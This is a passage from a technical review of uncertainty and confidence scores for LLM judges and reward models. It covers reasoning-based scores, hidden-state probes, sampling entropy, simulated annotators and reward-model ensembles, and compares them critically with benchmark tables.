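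The method performed worse on two other benchmarks, with the two smaller Qwen judges. On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.583, slightly below the 0.589 of swap-and-vote, and its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.2%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the judge picks the safer of two responses, the same judge's AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.671 from a single call. Swapping the order corrects for position bias, but it can't help when the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

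### Signals from the written reasoning

VERDI, which Qi and colleagues developed at Indeed, checks a judge's written reasoning for signs that it doesn't support the verdict. It applies to judges that check claims against a source document, and it needs neither token probabilities nor a second call.

The judge's prompt asks it to list the claims in a text, look for evidence for each one, and combine the results into a "yes" or "no". Software then computes three scores from what the judge wrote:

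$$\text{step-verdict alignment} = \frac{\text{steps whose conclusion supports the verdict}}{\text{steps that reach a conclusion}},$$

$$\text{claim-level margin} = \frac{\text{claims on the majority side}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

The third, the evidence grounding score, is the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source, weighted by length. A quotation counts as real if at least 80% of its tokens match. VERDI adds four simple counts: the length of the reasoning, hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines the seven features $x_j$ into a confidence:

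$$c = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{7}\beta_j x_j\Bigr).$$

The example that Qi and colleagues give also shows a weakness of step-verdict alignment. A generated text makes three claims about a job applicant. The judge finds evidence for two, labels the third as fabricated, and answers "no", which is correct because the prompt says that one fabricated claim is enough for a "no". Qi and colleagues report an alignment of 2/3, but by their own definition it is 1/3, since only one of the three steps supports "no". Alignment will therefore tend to be low whenever the judge correctly rejects a mostly accurate text, and the regression has no feature for the verdict that could correct for this.

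On public benchmarks, VERDI nevertheless ranked verdicts much better than token probability. SciFact, the third benchmark, contains scientific claims to check against biomedical abstracts.

| Judge and score | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, length of reasoning | 0.561 | 0.574 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
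| GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |

The comparison somewhat favours VERDI, because its weights come from labelled verdicts, while token probability was used without any labels. A regression on token probability alone could have learned to reverse the score on SummEval, which would raise its AUROC to 0.629 and narrow the gap from 0.346 to 0.088. Reversal would make little difference on FEVER and SciFact, where token probability was close to chance. VERDI also did better than chance with three Qwen3.5 judges whose token probabilities ranked verdicts worse than chance, though its AUROCs were lower, from 0.560 to 0.699.

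Indeed's own checks of generated text give a more mixed result. The judge was again GPT-4.1-mini, with about 476 human-labelled items per check.

| What the judge checks | Token probability | Verbalised confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there are any factual claims | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Whether the claims have support in the source | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Whether details match the source | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
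| Whether the content is relevant | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Whether the text is logically coherent | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Grammar | 0.995 | – | 1.000 |
| Whether the text overpromises | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI lost on the first and last checks. The loss on the first is weak evidence against it, because the judge was right on 98.7% of those items, leaving only about six errors to rank. The loss on the last, overpromising, is easier to explain, because the judge has no list of claims to verify and its reasoning therefore contains little for the alignment and evidence scores to measure. VERDI did best where the judge had to compare specific facts with a document.

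It is less clear that inconsistent reasoning is what VERDI detects. Qi and colleagues refitted the regression with only some of the features:

| Features | Indeed, GPT-4.1-mini | Indeed, GPT-5.4-mini | SummEval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.642 | 0.750 |
| Four simple counts | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.690 |
| Three reasoning scores | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.704 |

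On three of the four datasets, counting words and quotations worked better than the three scores that motivate the method. Such counts may reflect the habits of one prompt or the difficulty of one kind of document, and Qi and colleagues say they don't transfer to other material. The full model often didn't transfer either. Weights fitted on Indeed's data had an AUROC of only 0.517 on SummEval, though weights fitted on FEVER had 0.761 on Indeed's data.

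The results also depend on how the software reads the judge's reasoning. The simplest version searches for phrases such as "supported" and "no evidence". A small language-inference model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, can replace this search. With alignment alone, the phrase search had a higher AUROC for whether claims had support (0.821 against 0.666), but the inference model had a much higher AUROC for relevance (0.886 against 0.528), where the judge's wording is less regular.

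Some errors are impossible for either version to detect. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8 because the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading.

### Linear probes on hidden states

Users who run the judge on their own hardware can read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes, small models that take these numbers as input, to predict whether a judge's verdict was right.

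The judge first writes its reasoning and verdict. The probe then takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token at a middle layer (layer 16 for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter judges, layer 32 for the 70-billion ones) and computes a weighted sum, which it limits to the range from 0 to 1:

$$c = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; w^\top h + b)\bigr).$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts from a collection called PPE. Half came from tasks with a correct answer, such as maths and coding, and half from human preferences between chatbot answers. The judge doesn't change, and the probe adds almost no compute to a call.

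The table shows the calibration error of the probe and of verbalised confidence, averaged over six judges. Three were ordinary Llama and Qwen models, and three were versions trained for judging, known as J1. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Verbalised confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.066 |
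| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.129 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the first three but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to the probe's caution, which they consider useful where mistakes are costly. A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned how often judges are right on its training data. Average accuracy across the judges tested was 63% on PPE's human preferences and 86% on RewardBench, so a probe trained on the harder material would be underconfident on the easier one. Verbalised confidence, in turn, may look well calibrated on RewardBench only because most of the verdicts there are right.

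For rejection, the AUROCs matter more, and these improved far less. On JudgeBench they were:

| Judge | Maximum token probability | Verbalised confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
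| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

On average, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.012 higher than that of the judge's stated number, and for GPT-OSS it was lower. The experiment used 620 JudgeBench pairs, too few to make differences of that size reliable. The probe's main benefit is therefore better calibration, which other methods can also achieve with labelled verdicts. The calibration results compare a probe fitted to 4,000 labels with stated numbers fitted to none. Platt scaling of the stated numbers with the same labels would be a fairer test and could plausibly close much of the calibration gap.

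The training loss also affects which benchmarks the probe is well calibrated on. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the Brier score with cross-entropy, the calibration error for Llama 70B rose from 0.037 to 0.150 on PPE's correct-answer tasks but fell from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench. Each probe is also specific to one judge. If fine-tuning the judge changes what its hidden states encode, the developer has to retrain the probe on labelled verdicts from the new version.

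## Uncertainty from repeated judgements

A judge that writes out its reasoning might reach a different verdict on another run. For example, it might detect a dropped minus sign in one run and answer "yes, there is an error", then miss it in the next and answer "no". In a single call, the label probability after the rationale mostly reflects the conclusion already written there. Calling the judge several times shows how much its verdict depends on which rationale it writes.

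Repeating a judgement helps only if something relevant changes between calls. If a judge answers with a single word, sampling that word ten times from the same prompt only estimates a probability that the user could have read after one call. The methods below therefore vary the reasoning, the examples in the prompt or the model.

### CoT Entropy

Ye and colleagues designed CoT Entropy for judging the steps of maths solutions. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They adapted the method from semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal described in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy over the groups. For example, ten equally likely answers to a question about Australia's capital might all be worded differently, with six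 naming Canberra and four naming Sydney. The entropy over wordings is then ln 10 = 2.30, and the entropy over meanings is 0.673. If all ten named Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30, but the entropy over meanings would be zero.

A judge's replies are easier to group because each one ends in "yes" or "no". The user samples $N$ rationales $c_1, \dots, c_N$, reads the normalised label probabilities after each one, averages them and takes the entropy of the average:

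$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\text{error} \mid x, c_i), \qquad \text{CoTE} = -\bigl[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the problem and the steps so far.

Suppose seven of ten rationales give an error probability of 0.1 and three give 0.9. The mean is (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9)/10 = 0.34, and its entropy is 0.641 nats (using natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.693. Ye and colleagues also tested a discrete version that counts only votes, so it needs no token probabilities. In this example, three of the ten votes are for "error", which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats.

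The two values are close here, but vote counting loses information. Ten votes allow only six different entropies, from a unanimous result to a five-five split, so many verdicts have the same entropy. The final word is also partly random, so a rationale with an error probability of 0.1 still ends in "yes" about one time in ten. If 70% of all the rationales the judge might write gave 0.1 and the rest gave 0.9, the share of "yes" votes in a sample of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the mean probability. Averaging the probabilities loses this advantage if they are all close to 0 or 1, because the mean is then almost the same as the vote share.

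Ye and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways that don't quite match. Their equation averages the probabilities over all rationales, as above. Their step-by-step instructions are to group the replies by verdict and add up the class probabilities within each group. Read literally, the instructions give 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 for "no" and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for "yes", or 0.70 and 0.30 after normalising, and the entropy is 0.611 again. The equation is the better version to reimplement because it includes the probability of the other label under each rationale.

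A bigger problem is that the entropy doesn't depend on which verdict the judge gave. Ye and colleagues took the verdict from a separate call at a temperature of 0.1 and the entropy from ten calls at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the sampled words more random). If the verdict is "no error" but the ten samples give a mean error probability of 0.9, the entropy is only 0.325, so the verdict looks reliable even though the samples contradict it. Using 1 minus the mean probability of the verdict's label as the uncertainty score would fix this, as would taking the verdict from the mean probability. Neither requires more calls.

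### The experiment on maths solutions

Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judged 1,152 steps from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to competition maths problems. Ye and colleagues used only 150 of the 500 test problems to save computation. They counted the 129 steps with a negative label as faulty and treated neutral labels as "no error".

They compared CoT Entropy with several scores that use the same ten samples:

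- Naive entropy averages the negative log-probability per token over the sampled replies. It is high when the wording is hard to predict, whatever the verdict.
- P(True), from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, shows the judge its own verdict beside the ten sampled alternatives and asks whether the verdict is true. The probability of "True" is the confidence.
- Embedding similarity converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar these lists are on average. Low similarity counts as uncertainty. Ye and colleagues tried a small embedding model, MiniLM, and a larger one, NV-Embed.

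The table gives the mean over five random seeds. AU-F1C is the area under the Rejection-F1 curve between 30% and 100% of steps kept. Dividing it by 0.70, the width of that range, gives the average F1 in the last column.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC (right verdicts positive) | AU-F1C | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.521 | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.742 | 0.265 | 0.38 |
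| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.671 | 0.302 | 0.43 |
| Embedding similarity, MiniLM | 0.661 | 0.862 | 0.304 | 0.43 |
| Embedding similarity, NV-Embed | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.330 | 0.47 |
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.885 | 0.348 | 0.50 |

CoT Entropy was best on all three measures and had the highest Rejection-F1 at every share of judgements kept from 60% to 96%. The discrete version had lower Rejection-F1. Ye and colleagues suggest that two rationales with the same verdict can support it to different degrees, and that vote counting does not capture this difference.

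The lead in AUROC over MiniLM is only 0.019, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.017 and 0.029. NV-Embed had a higher F1 than MiniLM, but MiniLM had the higher AUROC and AUPRC. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that NV-Embed did better because it represents meaning better, therefore fits only the F1 results.

P(True) may beat random rejection on AU-F1C despite its very low AUROC because it was higher for "error" verdicts, which would shift the class balance among the steps that remain after rejection. The judge flagged about 305 steps as faulty, 218 of them wrongly, and passed about 847, 42 of them wrongly. A score based only on the verdict, ranking every "error" verdict as more confident than every "no error" verdict and ordering each group randomly, would have an AUROC of 0.13 but an AU-F1C of about 0.295, which also beats random rejection.

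The reverse of this score, which ranks every "no error" verdict as more confident than every "error" verdict, gives an AUROC of 0.87, far above the 0.680 of CoT Entropy, even though it uses nothing about a step except its verdict. It would be useless in practice, because the user would reject every "error" verdict before any "no error" verdict, and its AU-F1C would be about 0.09. An AUROC pooled over both verdicts is therefore hard to interpret on data this unbalanced. Separate AUROCs for the two verdicts would show whether a score can tell correct "error" verdicts from false alarms. The AU-F1C of CoT Entropy is well above that of either verdict-only score, which is better evidence that it adds information beyond the verdict.

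That evidence comes from one judge and one dataset. The AUROC of 0.680 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the verdicts are treated as independent, and a larger one after accounting for steps that come from the same solution. F1 depends on only 129 faulty steps. The annotators stopped labelling each solution at its first error, so the judge never had to assess a step that followed a mistake, which a process reward model often has to do. The judge was a prompted maths model from 2024. Stronger judges make fewer and probably different errors, which could change the ranking of the scores.

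### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Ye and colleagues also used the samples to ask why the judge was uncertain. They split the total entropy into an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy after each rationale, and an epistemic part, which is the remainder:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

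Here $p_i$ is the error probability after rationale $i$, and $H$ is the two-label entropy used above. The epistemic part estimates the mutual information between the verdict and the rationale, which is how much knowing the rationale would reduce uncertainty about the verdict. The first row of the table is the earlier example.

| Error probabilities after ten rationales | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Votes only |
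|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.1, three at 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.611 |
| All ten at 0.34 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven at 0.001, three at 0.999 | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.603 | 0.611 |

In the second row, the judge gives the same label probabilities after every rationale, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the judge votes for the more probable label each time, the votes are unanimous.

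Total uncertainty gave the highest Rejection-F1, epistemic uncertainty was almost as good, and aleatoric uncertainty was worse, but all three did better than random scores. Ye and colleagues infer that most of the errors they identified came from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from noisy labels.

This inference is weak. In Bayesian statistics, epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the models that remain plausible given the data, weighted by how plausible each one is (the posterior). Ye and colleagues replace those models with rationales sampled from one model with fixed weights. The spread of these samples depends partly on the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the rationales would hardly differ and the epistemic part would nearly vanish, although the model would have learned nothing new. A judge that has learned a theorem wrongly may also repeat the same mistake in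 every rationale, and the epistemic part would then be zero despite the gap in the judge's knowledge.

The result may also follow from the format of the replies. The judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the label probability after each rationale may be nearly 0 or 1. In that case, as the third row of the table shows, 99% of the entropy counts as epistemic, whatever the source of the error. If many replies are like this, the epistemic part would predict errors almost as well as the total because the two would be nearly equal. A histogram of the label probabilities would show how many replies are like this.

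Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use the terms the other way round. They treat variation among samples from one model as aleatoric and look for epistemic uncertainty in the disagreement between models. If $s$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers, their quantities are

$$\text{aleatoric} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{within}}, \qquad \text{total} = 1 - \overline{s}_{\text{across}}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \overline{s}_{\text{within}} - \overline{s}_{\text{across}},$$

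where the first average compares the model's answers with each other and the second compares them with the answers of a group of models.

The experiments covered ten tasks, including question answering, translation and maths, and used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Two answers from each of the five models predicted errors better than ten answers from one model, although the total number of answers was the same. Disagreement between models was most useful when a single model's answers were consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a single model, the wrong ones had significantly more cross-model disagreement than the right ones.

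Repeated samples from one judge probably miss confident errors for the same reason, but comparing different models may work less well for verdicts. Models that get an open question wrong often give different wrong answers, so their disagreement reveals an error, but if two judges are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they always agree and the comparison misses the error.

### Repeated sampling with other judges

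Results from other judges are less favourable to sampling. Radharapu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on seven judges that reason before choosing the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.542 to 0.669 and averaged 0.607, compared with averages of 0.604 for the judges' stated confidence and 0.525 for token probability. Compared with stated confidence, semantic entropy helped the weakest judge, Llama 8B, most (0.547 against 0.468), but it did worse for the two Qwen judges.

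Radharapu and colleagues took the majority vote of ten sampled verdicts and used the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. Averaged over six judges, the calibration error was higher than for stated confidence on all four benchmarks (0.190 against 0.162 on JudgeBench). The Llama judges were overconfident, often repeating the same wrong verdict, while the Qwen judges were underconfident. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this difference to the model family, but it could also come from the response format, because the Llama judges named the better answer while the Qwen judges scored each answer out of ten. They also tried other settings from 5 to 30 samples, but 10 gave the best calibration for most judges, and larger numbers tended to make the judges overconfident.

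Qi and colleagues compared VERDI, their score based on the written reasoning, with CoT-UQ, which they describe as sampling several lines of reasoning and using their agreement as the confidence. Five samples from GPT-4.1-mini gave an AUROC of 0.652 on SummEval and 0.582 on FEVER, using 500 items from each. VERDI had 0.667 and 0.737 on the same items, with one call instead of five. The difference on SummEval is well within the margin of error, and VERDI had the advantage of training on labelled verdicts. On FEVER, though, agreement among five samples was barely better than counting the words in the reasoning, which had an AUROC of 0.574 on the full dataset.

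Voting looked worst in the *SCOPE* experiments, where agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.5 or less in five of six combinations of judge and benchmark. Badshah and colleagues blame the small number of possible values, since five votes on two options can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. This creates many ties, which pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but can't push it below. The accuracies are also odd, because voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench from 73.1% to 84.3%. If the judge gave only a one-word verdict, as in the rest of the experiment, the most probable word should nearly always win the vote and accuracy should hardly change. The sampled runs may have differed in another way, for example by including reasoning, so these AUROCs are poor evidence against voting in general.

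Combining agreement with stated confidence may make better use of the samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the combination ranked models' own answers better, on average, than either score alone, and that more samples improved all three scores. A user could ask a judge to state its confidence in each sampled reply, but the scores may work differently on a judge's verdicts than on answers to questions.

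### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues vary the examples in the prompt instead of the reasoning. Their method, Simulated Annotators, imitates the practice of asking several people and checking whether they agree. Each prompt contains a few comparisons with the choices that one human annotator made, and asks the judge to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. The judge answers immediately, without reasoning. With $N$ annotators, and $D_j$ for the examples from annotator $j$, the confidence is

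$$c = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, D_j),$$

and the verdict is the label $y$ with the highest average. Jung and colleagues mostly used five annotators with five examples each. If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68.

The calculation is nearly the same as for CoT Entropy, except that the examples change between calls instead of the rationales. When there are only two labels, this is the only difference that can affect the ranking, because taking the entropy leaves the order unchanged.

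Jung and colleagues tested the score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers from chat assistants, and on TL;DR, which compares summaries of online posts. For GPT-4-turbo, they added two controls. One kept the example comparisons but assigned the choices at random, and the other used the majority choice instead of one person's.

| Judge and score | AlpacaEval: ECE | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | TL;DR: AUROC |
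|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4-turbo, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4-turbo, majority choices | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4-turbo, individual choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, token probability | 0.293 | 0.581 | 0.228 | 0.653 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, individual choices | 0.058 | 0.632 | 0.043 | 0.704 |
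| Mistral-7B, token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B, individual choices | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

The method improved calibration and AUROC for all three judges on both datasets. On AlpacaEval, it raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, but random choices alone raised it to 0.705, more than three-quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement can't come from imitating real people. More likely, changing the examples disturbs the judge, and verdicts that flip under an irrelevant change are less reliable. On TL;DR, random choices raised AUROC by only 0.003, out of a total gain of 0.024, so the human choices did matter there. It made little difference on either dataset whose choices were used, which is convenient because most datasets have only one label per comparison.

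Some evidence suggests that the score reflects real disagreement between people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer for comparisons the system accepted, against 81.5% for those it rejected. Accepted and rejected comparisons did not differ significantly in the answers' relative length or in how many words they shared. Disagreement between prompts therefore partly reflects disagreement between people, which is aleatoric by the usual definition. Ye and colleagues' decomposition would count variation between the averaged contexts as epistemic, which is another reason to be careful with those labels.

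Simulated Annotators did much worse in the *SCOPE* experiments. With the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judges, its AUROC was 0.038 to 0.112 lower than that of token probability from a single call on all three benchmarks. With the 14-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.704 for token probability and 0.777 for bidirectional preference entropy, which averages over both orders of the answers.

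But Badshah and colleagues replaced the average probability with the share of the five simulated annotators that voted for the majority verdict, which can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. In the example above, the confidence would be 0.6, the same as if three annotators barely favoured one side and two barely favoured the other. Their result is a good reason to be wary of using the score without token probabilities. It is unclear whether the original version would also have lost, but rerunning it on the same comparisons would be a simple way to find out.

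Jung and colleagues also tried sampling rationales, as CoT Entropy does, but on preferences instead of maths. They had Mistral-7B write 20 rationales for each comparison and computed several scores from them:

| Score | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no reasoning | 0.457 | 0.613 |
| Average label probability after 20 rationales | 0.527 | 0.637 |
| Word overlap between rationales | 0.478 | 0.520 |
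| Number of different meanings among rationales | 0.513 | 0.545 |
| Semantic entropy of rationales | 0.572 | 0.650 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.632 | 0.654 |

CoT Entropy is essentially based on the average label probability, which here did only slightly better than one call without reasoning. On TL;DR, semantic entropy almost matched Simulated Annotators but needed four times as many calls, each with a full rationale. Jung and colleagues also report that the best sampling method did worse than the control with random choices, but that control used GPT-4-turbo, so the two results come from different judges.

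Rationales may help more in maths because careful checking can show whether a step is correct, while a fluent argument can be made for either of two chat answers. The experiments can't confirm this because they used different models: one used a 72-billion-parameter maths model and the other a much weaker general model.

### What the extra calls cost

The difference in compute is larger than the number of calls suggests, because a rationale may be hundreds of tokens long and a bare verdict only a few. The table lists what each score required in the experiments above.

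| Score | Calls per verdict | What the judge writes | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | a bare verdict | needed |
| Bidirectional preference entropy | 2 | 2 bare verdicts | needed |
| Simulated Annotators | 5 | 5 bare verdicts | needed |
| Majority vote, Radharapu and colleagues | 10 | 10 rationales | not needed |
| CoT Entropy | 11 | 11 rationales | needed, except for the discrete version |
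| P(True), Ye and colleagues | 12 | 11 rationales and a bare answer | needed |
| Semantic entropy, Jung and colleagues | 20 | 20 rationales | needed |

Semantic entropy also needs a second model to group the rationales by meaning. Simulated Annotators generates little text but uses long prompts, since each contains five worked comparisons as well as the new one. CoT Entropy uses the same prompt for all ten samples, so a user with their own hardware can process it once and spend most of the compute on generating the rationales. Even so, a solution in PRM800K has about eight steps, and checking them all takes about 85 rationales.

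Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so their users can often only count votes. Qi and colleagues say voting is impossible with GPT-5.4-mini because users can't set its temperature while reasoning is on. This seems too strong, since repeated calls can still return different reasoning, even though users can't control how much it varies.

Fewer samples may be enough. Jung and colleagues varied the number of simulated annotators in a system that passes uncertain comparisons from cheap judges to GPT-4 and aims for 85% agreement with people. On Chatbot Arena, the system accepted 60.9% of comparisons with one annotator and 63.2% with five. The cost more than quadrupled, from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of judging every comparison once with GPT-4. A single call with a few examples in the prompt is therefore a sensible baseline for any method that needs more calls.

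## Uncertainty in trained reward models

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas an LLM judge can produce new reasoning when called again. The score also has no fixed zero and doesn't indicate how much training data supports it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer wherever a user needs a probability. To get an uncertainty score, developers can use the gap between two rewards or change the model to output more than one number.

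### Closeness and ignorance

The gap, or margin, takes almost no computation, and it can be well calibrated on familiar material. *WildReward* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the margins of a reward model trained on everyday user conversations. It fitted the scaling on half of the "normal" part of RM-Bench and measured a calibration error of only 2.76% on the other half.

However, a margin measures how close two answers are, and a small one can have two quite different causes. In this invented example, five reward models trained on the same data score two pairs of answers:

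| Pair | Margins from the five models | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3.0, −2.0, 1.0, −3.0, 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

A user who sees only the mean margin gets a confidence of 0.52 for both pairs. In pair 1, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The models all score the two answers about equally, so people would probably be divided too, and more training data would not help. The uncertainty in pair 2 is epistemic, as the models give different margins because the training data did not establish which answer is better.

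A margin can also be large when the model is wrong. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a strong open reward model that was right on only 46.6% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which test whether a model can ignore an attractive style. Accuracy below 50% suggests that style was driving the scores, and such a model can score the wrong answer far above the right one. An ensemble can also miss this kind of error, because its models would all agree if they shared the same bias toward style.

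### Ways to estimate reward uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four methods, puts them all in one form. Each method gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which together make an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$. The factor $\beta$ sets the width. For a second answer with reward $r'$ and uncertainty $u'$, the probability that people prefer $y$ then lies between

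$$\sigma\bigl(r - r' - \beta(u+u')\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\bigl(r - r' + \beta(u+u')\bigr).$$

The most common method is an ensemble. A language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding (a list of numbers), and $K$ small networks called heads each convert it into a reward $r_k$. The reward and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r)^2}.$$

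*RewardUQ* used 20 heads. They add little computation because the language model runs only once, but heads trained on the same data can converge on the same function. A penalty during training therefore keeps each head near its random starting point. No head can recover information that the embedding lacks, so another version trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself. *RewardUQ* used eight adapters, each of which produces its own embedding and requires its own pass through the model.

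Dropout sampling gets its variation from a single trained model by switching off a random selection of numbers in the embedding on each pass. The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward head. It uses DPO, a training method in which the reward is implicit in how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the original model:

$$r = \lambda\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}\bigr) + c(x).$$

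Here $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the answer, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Twenty dropout patterns give 20 rewards, whose mean and standard deviation are used as before.

A Bayesian linear head replaces the sample of models with a formula. The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding $z$, and the method approximates the range of plausible weights by a normal distribution around the best ones, $\hat\theta$:

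$$r = \hat\theta^{\top} z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, $\lambda$ sets how tightly the weights cluster around zero before training, and $w_i$ is largest for pairs with a margin near zero. An answer gets a high $u$ if its embedding points in a direction in which the chosen and rejected answers rarely differed. *RewardUQ* sets every $w_i$ to 1, which lets developers add new pairs without recomputing the whole sum.

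Other developers train the model to output a variance $s^2$ alongside each reward. The preference probability is then an average over random noise in the margin:

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(r - r' + \varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; s^2 + s'^2).$$

More noise moves the probability towards 0.5. With a margin of 2, the probability falls from 0.88 without noise to about 0.73 when both variances are 4. But a margin of 1 without noise also gives 0.73, so no number of labels for that pair alone could distinguish a strong, noisy preference from a weak, noiseless one. The variance represents noise in the preferences and doesn't necessarily rise on unfamiliar answers. *RewardUQ* left these models out of its experiments.

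### The arbitrary constant

Xu and colleagues object that the uncertainty of a single reward is an ill-posed quantity. Because only differences between scores matter, even unlimited preference data would leave a constant $C(x)$ undetermined for each prompt $x$. Models in an ensemble can therefore agree completely about preferences and still produce very different scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Margin |
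|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −8 | −9 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With $\beta = 2$, the interval for A runs from −18 to 22 and the interval for B from −19 to 21, so the ensemble looks very uncertain about a preference that all its heads share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds that the median and minimum of such an ensemble are meaningless. The minimum, which developers use as a cautious reward, comes from the head with the lowest constant.

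The Bayesian head has the same problem. Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt is identical for both answers and cancels in $z_i^+ - z_i^-$. Training therefore never reduces the uncertainty about that part's weight, and this uncertainty inflates $u$ for every answer without affecting any preference.

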